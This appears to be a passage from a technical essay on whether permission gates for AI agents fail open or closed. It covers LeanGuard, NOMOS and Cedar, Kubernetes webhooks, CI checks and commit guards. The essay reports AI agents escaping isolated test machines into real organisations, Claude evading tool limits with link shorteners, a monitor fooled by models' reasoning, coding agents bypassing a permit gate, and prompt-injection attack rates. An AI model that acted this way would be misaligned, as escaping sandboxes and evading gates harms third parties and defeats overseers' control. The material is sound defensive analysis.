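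In 217 cases, an enforcement point dropped a call's arguments, but the decision changed in only 120 of them. The suite caught the other 97 because it also compared the request that reached the decision point with the original call. If the shop's gate stops passing on the reason for each refund, no test of today's policy will fail, but a rule about reasons that the shop adds later will not work.

A broader test uses mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change each, usually made automatically. If the shop's rule reads `amount <= 50`, a mutant might read `amount < 50`. Test refunds of $38 and $380 give the same results in both versions, so the mutant survives. A test refund of exactly $50 would expose it. Each survivor suggests a missing test, though some changes make no difference. For example, `days <= 30` and `days < 31` are the same rule when days are whole numbers.

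Of 149 mutants of the code at the enforcement points, 73 survived Oathpost's own test cases. One removed the request field that records whose authority the agent is acting on, but the generated cases caught that change.

Shaw also made 350 mutants of the policy engines and their supporting code, and ran them against nearly all the cases, including the generated ones.

| Mutated code | Mutants | Engines disagreed | Other sign of trouble | Survived | No result |
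|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in OPA | 179 | 121 | 7 | 45 | 6 |
| Python engine | 63 | 56 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Code that both engines share | 108 | 51 | 18 | 38 | 1 |
| **Total** | **350** | **228** | **29** | **86** | **7** |

The two engines disagreed on at least one case for 228 of the 343 mutants that gave a result. The live gate would answer a request like that with a 503, so the second engine turns many programming errors into refusals. A quarter of the mutants survived every case. Shaw did not remove harmless mutants, so the true share of missed errors is lower by an unknown amount.

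### Faults that both engines share

Mutants survived most often in the shared code, where 38 of the 107 with a result survived. Both engines use the same helper routines to interpret values such as network addresses and file paths. An error there is a common-mode fault, because it can give both engines the same wrong input. If a shared routine in the shop's gate reads the amount "1,380" only as far as the comma, both engines compare $1 with the $50 limit and allow the refund, and the shop pays $1,380.

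Comparing the engines cannot reveal such an error. Five of the shared-code mutants showed up only because a case gave a different answer from the one its author had written down. The live gate also misses errors in the changes a policy requires to a call's arguments, such as removing an access key before the call goes out, because it compares only which rules failed in each engine. Seven mutants altered only those changes. The gate would have answered as usual, and only the more thorough comparison in the test suite detected them.

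Removing all shared code would not make the engines independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. If one programmer mishandles an unusual address, another is more likely to mishandle it too. Oathpost's two engines also have the same author, who may have misunderstood a rule the same way in both.

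Agreement between the engines is therefore weak evidence that their error rate is very low. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often, once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

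More generated cases do not solve this, because a case without an expected answer can only show that the engines differ. With all 1,360 of them added, Shaw's tests detected 249 engine mutants, up from 243. To catch the misread comma, somebody has to write a case for a refund of "1,380" with the answer "refuse", and take that answer from the shop's policy, not from either engine.

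## LeanGuard, NOMOS and Cedar: permission rules checked by proof

A test case gives the right answer for one request, such as a refund of "1,380", while a proof can cover every possible request, as the B proofs did for the métro software on line 14. But someone must first state the policy mathematically. LeanGuard, a research gate, and Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, both apply proof to agent gates using Lean, a programming language whose checker also verifies mathematical proofs. NOMOS turns written policies into rules and checks them by simpler means. The makers of all three describe their work as verification, but they verify different parts of the gate.

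### How LeanGuard decides

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate with three kinds of rule. A permit places a call in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must hold whenever it applies, and a prohibition rules a call out. For a policy P, the gate examines a context c, which contains the proposed call, facts about the customer and the order, and the history of earlier events:

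```
D_P(c) = allow   ⇔   p(c) for at least one permit p
                 ∧   r(c) for every requirement r that applies
                 ∧   ¬f(c) for every prohibition f that applies
                 ∧   ErrorFree_P(c)
```

The last line is true only if every relevant rule evaluates without an error. If a bad restart leaves no rules loaded, no permit can hold, so the first line makes the formula refuse everything, whereas the ten-line refund gate approved everything. A gate that lost only its prohibitions would still approve requests that those prohibitions should have blocked.

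Suppose the shop writes one rule of each kind. The permit allows refunds of up to $50. The requirement is that the order arrived in the past 30 days. The prohibition blocks refunds while the customer is disputing the charge with their bank, because the shop could pay twice. The agent requests a $38 refund for a kettle that arrived 12 days ago.

| Part of the formula | Complete data | "Disputed" field missing |
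|---|---|---|
| Permit: the refund is at most $50 | true | true |
| Requirement: the order arrived in the past 30 days | true | true |
| Prohibition: the customer is disputing the charge | false | error |
| Every rule evaluated without error | true | false |
| **Decision** | **allow** | **deny** |

In the second case, a gate that read the missing field as "no dispute" would allow the refund. LeanGuard keeps an error separate from the answer "false", so a missing fact cannot result in permission. If the delivery date were missing instead, the requirement could not be met, and the gate would refuse even without the last line of the formula.

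LeanGuard takes its facts from a snapshot of the company's own data, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed. Rules can also refer to past events. For example, the shop could require that no earlier refund exists for the same order, which would stop the second of the ten $38 refunds on one kettle. The gate records an approved call before the call runs, and a single-use action counts as used from that moment, so an agent that loses the payment provider's reply cannot simply send the refund again.

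### What the theorem covers

LeanGuard's evaluator computes the decision. Sankar and colleagues also separately defined the policy language's meaning in temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about sequences of events. They proved that for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula under that definition. They extended the result to the authorisation rules and the complete decision, including the error condition.

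This rules out mistakes that are easy to make in ordinary code. For example, one of their policies requires a confirmation from the last ten minutes, and a programmer might measure the ten minutes from an earlier event instead of the current call. The equivalence also holds in both directions, so an evaluator that refused everything would not satisfy it.

Lean checks the proofs once, when the policy is built, and the gate does not construct proofs while the agent runs. A script rejects any theorem that depends on a nonstandard axiom or on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

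The theorem leaves two assumptions unproved. The first is that the adapter, which reads the company's data and derives the facts the rules use, reports those facts correctly. If it reports no dispute when there is one, the gate allows the refund and the theorem still holds, just as a proved interlocking would act on a miswired input. The second, the coverage condition, is that every consequential call passes through the gate.

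The rules also need checking by means other than proof. A language model drafted LeanGuard's rules for one benchmark from written policies, and people corrected the drafts. If the model and the people both overlooked a clause in a policy, the proofs cannot reveal the omission.

The proof also doesn't cover turning conversation into a record of consent. In that benchmark, a separate model call served as the confirmation screen, and it sometimes produced faulty records. For example, one approval left out the customer's payment limit.

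### What LeanGuard stopped, and what it cost

That benchmark, τ²-bench, has agents handle customer service for a simulated shop, airline and telecom company. Sankar and colleagues ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen language models. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that changed company data in ways the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The true number may be higher, because replaying the transcripts cannot establish whether the customer had consented.

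With the guard, the agents executed none. Sankar and colleagues note that this is guaranteed by construction, since the gate sends only calls that the policy allows. The result confirms that they connected the gate properly, but it is little evidence that the policy is complete. A language model that judged the episodes against the full written policy flagged 9.7% without the guard and 6.5% with it. Some of these flags were wrong, and others concerned clauses that the Lean policy left out.

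The guard slightly reduced task completion on τ²-bench. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. When the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

Some of the stopped calls provide direct evidence about whether LeanGuard refuses calls when faults occur. On τ²-bench, 72 calls stopped because the adapter failed over the precision of a price. On a second benchmark, DTap, another 388 stopped because of adapter or infrastructure faults, such as a failed request to the company's system. According to LeanGuard's logs, none of these calls ran. These faults were unplanned, so they do not replace fault injection, but they did trigger the error condition.

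DTap tests whether an attacker can make an agent do harm. A direct attack puts the harmful instruction in the user's request, and an indirect one hides it in material the agent reads.

| DTap result | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The drop in the last row comes mainly from the permissions in the test. Sankar and colleagues let the agent read the customer's records and public data but issued no permission to change anything, so it could not book a trip when a customer asked for one. In the medical tasks, the gate also blocked patient registration, and most later steps failed without a registered patient. In 1,918 harmless cases, the agents succeeded without the guard but failed with it. The table sorts these cases by the guard's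 first intervention.

| First intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refused to register the patient | 992 |
| Refused a change for which nobody had issued permission or approval | 810 |
| Could not determine the full effect of the call | 67 |
| Another error, such as a missing record | 36 |
| None (the two runs differed by chance) | 13 |

Without the medical tasks, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In travel, finance and legal work, both this rate and the success rate of direct attacks fell to zero. A gate that refused every change would have done equally well against those attacks. In telecom, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing completion of harmless tasks, but those tasks rarely required changes. DTap therefore shows that a read-only agent is hard to misuse, but not that LeanGuard can separate a legitimate payment from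 a harmful one. τ²-bench is a better test of that because its agents have real changes to make.

The gate admitted no state-changing call in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which no gate on tool calls can prevent. The DTap rates exclude 1,336 unguarded and 1,832 guarded episodes that the benchmark could not score.

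### Preconditions and prohibitions

The missing "disputed" field shows a general difference between two ways of writing a rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) defines a precondition as a rule that blocks a call until its condition holds, and a prohibition as one that blocks a call while its condition holds. If a fact the condition depends on is missing, the condition doesn't hold, so a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition silently lets it through.

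| Order record | Precondition: the record says "not disputed" | Prohibition: the record says "disputed" |
|---|---|---|
| Not disputed | runs | runs |
| Disputed | refuses | refuses |
| Field missing | refuses | runs |

With complete records the two rules behave identically, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

A precondition works like the vital relay, which gives permission only while current flows, so a missing fact leads to refusal just as a broken wire does. A prohibition works like a relay that must be energised to stop a train. A missing fact would then allow the action, just as a broken wire would leave the signal green. Railway engineers avoid that arrangement because relays fail in the de-energised position more often than in the energised one. Facts probably also go missing much more often than false ones appear, so policy authors have the same reason to prefer preconditions.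 In NOMOS, preconditions are the preferred form for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

Some prohibitions are hard to restate as positive requirements. If the shop refuses refunds to customers on a fraud list, honest customers are absent from the list, so a list left empty by a failed load would clear everyone. LeanGuard's error condition would help only if the adapter reported the failed load as an error. For such rules, the gate needs separate evidence that the list is complete and current.

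Yu and colleagues found this weakness in their own version of NOMOS, adapted for AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. In this version, a prohibition counted as false if the call lacked the argument the rule checked. A rule against unknown recipients checked the argument `recipient`, but the compiler had attached it to tools that use other names for the target, so the rule never blocked calls to those tools.

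On the Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks got through. Yu and colleagues then added a check that replaces such a rule with a broader one, which requires the user to have named the target. After that, no attack got through, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because many of them involve people or channels that the agent finds by reading.

### From a written policy to NOMOS rules

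NOMOS compiles a policy document into rules in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code repairs or rejects faulty rules, then keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from.

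The checks in the third step compare names. They test whether a tool exists, whether it accepts the argument that the rule reads, and whether any available tool could satisfy the condition. They also catch rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user first. That clause became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could have satisfied it. The compiler therefore exempted those two tools.

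For the airline policy in τ²-bench, the model proposed 79 rules, of which 29 had structural defects of this kind. For the retail policy, it proposed 53, of which 7 had such defects. The vote and merging duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate experiment with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Most of the defects that Yu and colleagues describe would have caused right-side failures, blocking legitimate work.

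The checks examine each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still block each other's way out. The checks also can't show whether a condition matches the meaning of its clause. Yu and colleagues therefore replay the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. One telecom clause allowed payment requests only for overdue bills, but the compiler reversed it. The faulty rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful conversations.

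To measure the effect of the finished gate, they used hand-written rules that differed from the compiled ones.

| τ²-bench policy | State-changing calls that broke a rule, no gate | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The reductions are large, but the starting rates depend on how strictly one reads the policy. If one "yes" from a customer can authorize a batch of changes, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. The gate did not significantly change the share of tasks that agents completed on a single attempt, but it made repeated success more likely on the airline tasks.

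The hand-written rules were also an imperfect check on the compiled airline rules. In a replay, they agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, but some of those refusals were wrong. The policy lets a customer with a basic economy ticket upgrade the cabin while keeping the same flights, but both rule sets blocked every change to such a booking. Comparing the rule sets could not reveal this common-mode fault, just as comparing Oathpost's two engines cannot reveal faults in the code they share. Yu and colleagues found it only by comparing refusals with the policy text, with help from another language model.

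On AgentDojo's banking tasks, none of 288 attacks sent money to the attacker's account. In 8 of them, the agent instead redirected the requested payment to someone the customer had paid before. The customer lost the money even though the gate followed its policy, which allows payments to known recipients.

### Cedar's proved model and tested code

Cedar is open source and handles permissions in many kinds of software, not only agents. It allows a request if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is. Two of the shop's rules could look like this:

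```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 50 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.disputed };
```

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that the team wrote Cedar twice. The first version is a model of 1,673 lines in Lean, kept short so that people can read it as the specification. The second is the production code, 15,693 lines in the language Rust. They proved seven properties of the model:

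- A satisfied forbid policy always leads to a denial.
- Without a satisfied permit policy, the request is denied.
- Every allowed request satisfies some permit policy.
- Neither the order of the policies nor duplicates affect the decision.
- Evaluating only the policies relevant to a request gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
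- Every function finishes.

They proved nothing about the Rust code, because they judged that the available tools could not yet handle it. They could have compiled the Lean model for production use, but expected the result to be hard to debug and maintain.

Instead, they compare the two versions by differential random testing. A program generates millions of policies, data sets and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day. This resembles the comparison of Oathpost's two engines, but agreement with Cedar's model is stronger evidence because properties of that model have been proved.

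The test generator first creates a schema, a description of the expected data, and then generates policies, data and requests that fit it. If these were generated separately, they would mostly refer to things that do not exist. Even with a schema, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false" and tested very little. A later generator reduced this to 9.7%.

The proof work exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could keep it running forever. Random testing found 21 more.

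| What the tests checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Production authoriser against the model | 6 |
| Production validator against the model | 4 |
| Whether a policy survives printing and reading back | 6 |
| Whether a policy survives automatic formatting | 2 |
| Whether validated policies run without type errors | 3 |

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the production code wrongly implemented `in`, the operator that tests whether somebody belongs to a group, and the generator never produced an input that exposed the error. Others were in the parser, which reads policy text. The parser has no Lean model, and the generator produced only well-formed policies. The theorems hold for every input to the model, but the production code has been shown to match the model only on the inputs tested.

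### A forbid rule that disappears

If the "disputed" field is missing, Cedar cannot evaluate the forbid policy above. According to its security page, Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. The permit policy still applies, so the shop pays the $38 refund that LeanGuard would refuse.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) demonstrates this with a rule that forbids connections to an administrator's system unless they come from a special network. When the request omitted the field that names the network, Cedar skipped the rule and allowed the connection. It reported the error separately from the decision, so an enforcement point that reads only the decision would miss it. Version 4.11.0 of Cedar's core library still has no other way to handle such errors.

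Cedar fails closed when it skips a faulty permit policy, but fails open when it skips a faulty forbid policy. This does not violate any of the seven theorems, because the first covers only forbid policies that are satisfied, and a policy that stops with an error is not satisfied. The proofs therefore establish default deny, but they do not rule out failing open when a forbid policy causes an error.

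The validator is the main protection. If the schema marks "disputed" as optional, the validator rejects the forbid policy until its author adds a test for whether the field exists. The position of that test matters:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when   { context has disputed && context.disputed };            // missing: runs

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
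unless { context has disputed && context.disputed == false };   // missing: refuses
```

Both versions remove the error. The first treats a missing field as meaning there is no dispute, so it still fails open, but now silently. The second requires evidence that there is no dispute, which makes it a precondition in NOMOS's sense.

The validation theorem covers only type errors, and only for requests that match the schema. Cedar's security page says more broadly that validated policies cause no runtime errors on such requests. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* reports that Cedar failed a test of whether validation catches arithmetic overflow and missing entities. If a forbid policy adds the requested refund to earlier ones, an agent could request an amount large enough to make the addition overflow, and Cedar would skip the policy.

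The same benchmark tests whether deny rules still apply when a runtime error occurs. It lists Cedar as failing, but that result is predicted, not measured. Rego, OPA's policy language, failed the test when Teleport's partner ran it. Teleport's own engine is in the comparison, and Teleport advises against using the results to rank products, but Cedar's documented behaviour supports the prediction.

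One Cloud Please suggests that developers can also override an "allow" whenever Cedar reports an error. This closes the gap for every forbid policy at once, but a fault in one policy can then block requests that another policy properly permits, which is a right-side failure.

### Cedar in front of agents

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now uses Cedar to control agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service in March. A gateway between the agent and its remote tools checks each call against Cedar policies. Once someone has attached a policy engine, the gateway refuses calls by default.

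Developers can describe the rules in ordinary language. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a language model translates the rules into Cedar, and the validator checks the result against a schema generated from the tools' descriptions. Cedar Analysis then turns the policies into formulas and checks them for logical errors, such as a policy that can never allow anything or one that allows everything.

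Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy over all possible requests. In an example from AWS, a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. A developer narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one denied, even though the added condition looks stricter. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive, while a test suite would catch the change only if it included a limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items. A person still has to decide whether the shop wanted the change.

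Another AWS example shows how a correct evaluation can use false input. The policy permits refunds of less than $500 and forbids them more than 90 days after the order date. It reads that date from the tool call, where AWS explains that the language model supplies the values. If the model gives yesterday's date for a year-old order, the prohibition does not apply. The shop should take the date from its order database, as LeanGuard's adapter would.

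Cedar also keeps no state between requests, so it cannot detect ten $38 refunds on one kettle unless the application supplies the running total. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that this lack of state limits rules about the order of an agent's actions. AWS has since documented policies that refer to earlier events. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites that feature and Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on past events. Dogwood's reference interpreter is not meant for production.

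### Which part is "formally verified"?

A vendor could call a gate built on any of these systems "formally verified", but the phrase would mean something different each time.

| System | Proved | Tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | The evaluator's decisions match the temporal-logic meaning of the rules, including errors | Agents' behaviour on two benchmarks | Faithful facts and consent records, correct rules, full coverage |
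| NOMOS | Nothing | The structure of each rule, and behaviour in recorded and live conversations | Conditions that match their clauses, correct evaluation code, full coverage |
| Cedar | Seven properties of the Lean model | Agreement between the model and the production code, and the parser | Correct policies and facts, safe handling of reported errors, full coverage |

LeanGuard best fits the phrase "checked by proof" because it runs the same Lean definitions that its theorems describe. The Lean compiler could still introduce a fault, as could the translator on line 14. Cedar could accurately be called "a formally verified model with tested production code." NOMOS states plainly that its checks are static. They mainly establish that a rule can operate, and its evidence of safety comes from the measured violation rates.

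The coverage assumption appears in every row. AWS says its policies apply to tool traffic routed through the gateway, and a proof about the evaluator does not cover actions that take another path.

Each system also depends on the surrounding program to hold the call until a decision arrives. LeanGuard's theorem covers only the answers its evaluator returns, so it does not apply when the evaluator crashes and returns nothing. Sankar and colleagues report no test in which they killed the evaluator. The surrounding program can easily let the call run by mistake, or its designers may choose to fail open. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built four gates from simple fixed rules for the τ²-bench airline tasks, raising one model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. They let the call run whenever a gate raises an exception, to avoid blocking legitimate work by mistake.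 In the same harness, even a fully proved evaluator would fail open whenever it crashed.

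## Deployment blocks: admission control, required checks and isolated test machines

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a cluster of machines, has an explicit setting for what happens when a policy check crashes.

### Admission control in Kubernetes

Every change to a cluster, such as starting a new version of the shop's website, begins as a request to the API server, which checks who sent it and whether they have permission. The API server can then pass the request to an admission webhook, a web service that allows or rejects the change. The API server is the enforcement point, and the webhook is the decision point. Suppose the shop's webhook rejects any program that did not come from the shop's build system.

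If the webhook does not answer, the outcome depends on a setting called `failurePolicy`:

```
failurePolicy: Fail       # reject the change
failurePolicy: Ignore     # continue without this webhook's verdict
```

The same setting covers failed connections and malformed replies, but, as with coding agents' hooks, it does not help if the webhook's own error handler returns "allowed".

The table lists the documented defaults for Kubernetes and for Kyverno and Gatekeeper, two common policy tools that work through webhooks. Gatekeeper uses OPA, the policy engine in Oathpost.

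| Check | Default when it gives no answer | Default time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes webhook, current interface (v1) | rejects the change | 10 seconds |
| Kubernetes webhook, old interface (v1beta1) | lets the change through | 30 seconds |
| Kubernetes' built-in validating policies | reject the change on an error | no network call |
| Kyverno | rejects the change | 10 seconds |
| Gatekeeper | lets the change through | 3 seconds |

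A Kubernetes configuration that omits `failurePolicy` failed open under the old interface, which version 1.22 removed, and fails closed under the new one. An auditor should therefore read the setting on the running cluster.

According to Gatekeeper's documentation, nothing enforces its rules while the webhook is down, and a periodic audit has to find any violating objects admitted during the outage. That may be enough for a missing label, which somebody can correct later, but not for a job that starts paying refunds as soon as it runs.

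The built-in policies run inside the API server, so they don't depend on a separate service that could fail. Kubernetes applies a policy only after an administrator creates a binding, which sets where it applies. Without a binding, the policy still appears in the cluster's list but has no effect.

### A gate that blocks its own repair

A webhook often runs on the same cluster it checks changes to. If the machine running the shop's webhook fails, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement on another machine, but starting a program is a change that needs the webhook's approval. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server rejects the replacement because no webhook is running to approve it, and all other changes that need the webhook's approval stay blocked until somebody intervenes.

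Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook configurations through webhooks, so an administrator can always remove a broken one. Kyverno's documentation advises excluding key parts of the cluster, especially the part where Kyverno runs.

Because of these exemptions, an agent with credentials to edit the webhook configuration can switch the gate off, and one that can start programs in an exempt area can avoid it. Gatekeeper addresses part of this with a second webhook that controls who may mark an area as exempt. This second webhook defaults to `Fail`, while the main one defaults to `Ignore`. An auditor of an agent gate has to list every exemption and check which credentials can use it.

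### When a skipped check counts as a pass

Before a change reaches the cluster, it usually goes through a build pipeline, which runs tests on the proposed code. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a developer submits the change as a pull request. The project can mark some checks as required, and GitHub blocks the merge until they succeed. According to its documentation, GitHub handles missing results in different ways.

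| What happened to the required check | How GitHub counts it | Can the change merge? |
|---|---|---|
| It ran and failed | failure | no |
| A filter skipped the whole workflow | pending | no |
| A condition skipped the single job | success | yes |
| It ended with a "neutral" result | acceptable | yes |

A workflow is a set of jobs, and the outcome depends on whether GitHub skips the whole workflow or a single job. The behavior in the third row can hide a failed test. Suppose the shop requires only a final job called `all-tests`, which waits for the other test jobs. If one of them fails, GitHub by default skips `all-tests` and counts the skip as success. GitHub's documentation recommends making such a job run whatever the earlier results. The job must then check those results itself and fail unless every one is a success.

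GitLab is stricter when a project turns on the "Pipelines must succeed" setting. A skipped pipeline then blocks the merge unless the project also chooses to count skipped pipelines as successful.

GitHub lets a project accept a required check's result only from a named application. Without that restriction, anyone with write access to the repository can report that the check passed, and that may include the agent whose change is waiting.

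### The commit guard that had stopped scanning

A check can also run, report success and have examined nothing. In *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026), a programmer describes a guard that scanned each change for passwords and confidential terms before Git, the version-control software, recorded it. Git called a wrapper script, which got its list of forbidden patterns from a Python program:

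```
eval "$(python3 helper.py)"
```

The Python program needed the PyYAML package. Where the package was missing, the program stopped with an error and produced no patterns. The shell command `eval` then received empty text, which it treats as success. With no patterns, the wrapper found no violations and returned exit code 0, so Git committed the change unscanned. An error message appeared on the screen each time, but nobody noticed it.

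The computer had three copies of Python, and the one normally used had the package. The guard failed only in sessions that selected a copy without the package, so it seemed to work in ordinary use until a later audit showed that it had been weakened.

The repaired wrapper checks that the Python program reports success, that its output ends with an agreed completion marker, and that the list of patterns is not empty. The programmer also removed the need for PyYAML and confirmed that all three copies of Python produced the same policy.

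The repaired script still had another way to fail open. After finding forbidden text, the wrapper used the search tool `grep` to remove permitted exceptions, and it ignored any error from `grep`. The programmer later reproduced the effect with a harmless marker:

| List of exceptions | Matches left | Exit code from `grep` | Exit code with errors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, does not cover the marker | the marker | 0 | 0 |
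| Valid, covers the marker | none | 1 | 0 |
| Invalid | none | 2 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the wrapper could no longer distinguish a legitimate exception from a broken rule, so one typo in the exceptions could clear every violation. The live scan now validates the exceptions and blocks the commit if they are invalid. An AI review of the earlier scanner found five ways it could fail open, so the missing package was not an isolated problem.

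The programmer also wrote a health check, or "doctor", that runs at installation and at the start of each working day. It confirms that the policy is valid, that Git will call the guard, and that the installed scanner matches its source. Matching copies can share the same fault, so the programmer also ran tests with real commits, some containing text that should be blocked and others containing text that should pass. The health check needs monitoring too, because it reports no failures if it stops running. A missing result or one from last week must therefore count as a problem.

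### The permit gate that blocked a rollback

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate whose main failure was in its rules. Meiklejohn spent three weeks building it to slow down the coding agents working on Zabriskie, an app where friends discuss live concerts. Each pull request needed a permit, which the build pipeline checked. The permit was a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that its tests had passed.

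Agents skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times. Meiklejohn added a script to catch missing permits before the code left the developer's computer, but somebody had to install it separately in each copy of the project. The script also checked the files in the working folder, which could differ from the files being pushed. A later version regenerated the evidence before every push and then refused to continue because a file had changed, so no push could succeed, including one to repair the script.

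In April 2026, an agent added an animation to the live chat. The change had a valid permit and passed its tests, which covered only the loading screen. It crashed nearly every page once the page had finished loading, and users saw a blank app during a concert.

Meiklejohn estimated that reverting the change through a pull request would take ten minutes, because it would have to pass through the gate and the pipeline again. He instead rolled back three releases directly at Railway, the company that hosted the app. He later added a test that fails when a page reports an uncaught error.

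The gate blocked changes without permits, but a permit was poor evidence that the app worked. The gate also covered only changes made through the code repository, so anyone with the right access at Railway could alter the live app without a permit. This allowed a quick repair, but an agent with the same credentials could also have bypassed the gate. Teams should decide before an outage whether to keep such a bypass for emergencies.

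### Test machines that were not offline

AI laboratories use isolated machines as another kind of deployment block when they test how well a model can break into computer systems. They often switch off the model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability. The isolation is supposed to keep the agent away from live systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that this isolation had failed during tests, and in both cases agents broke into real organisations' systems.

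OpenAI's test machines could download software packages through an internal service with limited internet access. Agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach other addresses. Lu and Bengio (2026) report in *AI SAFETY* that an OpenAI team saw some unauthorised internet access in late May but did not understand its significance. The evaluations continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July.

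OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes machines in an outside partner's test environment that a misconfiguration had left openly connected to the internet, with no barrier to bypass. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the connection, and Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access.

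Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs during tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

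The first search was incomplete because it covered only runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic had not identified all of them. In August, while collecting records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including an incident from January. The open connection had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months. In September, Anthropic reported a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

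The September report also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company had largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, but it now concluded that their reasoning had favoured that belief despite strong evidence against it. When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on the old transcripts, a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed one incident because it relied on their claim that the environment was simulated. Like the Cambrian signallers' screen, the monitor took its information from the system it was checking. A record of outgoing connections would not depend on what the model believed.

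Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for partners require them to:

- allow no outside connection by default except to the model itself
- verify the isolation before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment
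- write limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment
- monitor each run and stop it if the agent goes beyond its permitted scope

For its internal tests, Anthropic added a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal evaluations found several other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

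Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists cases in which Claude got around restrictions on real websites or on its own tools. In some, it used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension applies until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

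A complete block is also easier to test than partial access. A tester can check for any outgoing connection, whereas a rule that allows some pages and forbids others needs a test for each way of disguising a forbidden address.

### One forbidden attempt a day

A daily refusal probe like guardscope's, using a harmless action that the gate must refuse, would have exposed some of these faults but not others. The table gives the likely result in each case.

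| Case | Daily attempt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes webhook down, set to `Ignore` | Submit a forbidden program | accepted, which exposes the fault |
| Commit guard without its package | Commit a forbidden marker | accepted only in an affected session |
| Commit guard with an invalid exception | Commit a forbidden marker | accepted, which exposes the fault |
| Meiklejohn's permit gate | Submit a change without a permit | refused, so the crash goes unnoticed |
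| Anthropic's partner's machines | Connect to an outside server | connected, which exposes the fault |
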